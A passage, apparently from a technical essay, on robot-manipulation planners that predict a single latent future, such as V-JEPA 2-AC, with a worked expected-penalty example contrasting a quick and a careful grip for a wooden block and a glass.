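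V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta, is an action-conditioned predictor built on a large video model, and it predicts one latent state. Assran and colleagues reported in 2025 that they trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of this data then used it to pick up and place objects. Meta's later RoboJEPA also predicts one latent state, as does the planner that Wang and colleagues ran on a robot arm pushing a block.

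These results show that a single future is often enough for slow manipulation of objects on a table. Little moves unless the arm moves it, and the camera shows most of what matters. If a block slips, the next image shows its new position and the planner tries again. These results are consistent with the collisions in Huang's obstacle experiment and MuZero's lower scores in 2048, because those tasks are different. Huang's mean planner collided in more than half of its runs, but his robot chose only once and one branch ended in a crash. In 2048, a random tile arrives after every move and affects all later moves.

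When a robot picks up objects from a table, the same uncertainty can matter for one object and not for another. Suppose a quick grip fails 20% of the time, while a careful grip fails 1% of the time but takes extra time, which carries a penalty of 5. A planner that predicts only the most likely future expects both grips to succeed, so it always chooses the quick one. This is the right choice for a wooden block, where a failure means a retry with a penalty of 3, because the expected penalty is 0.6 for the quick grip and 5.03 for the careful one. For a glass, where a failure carries a penalty of 100, the expected penalties are 20 and 6, so the quick grip is the wrong choice, and a test that uses only wooden blocks cannot reveal this.
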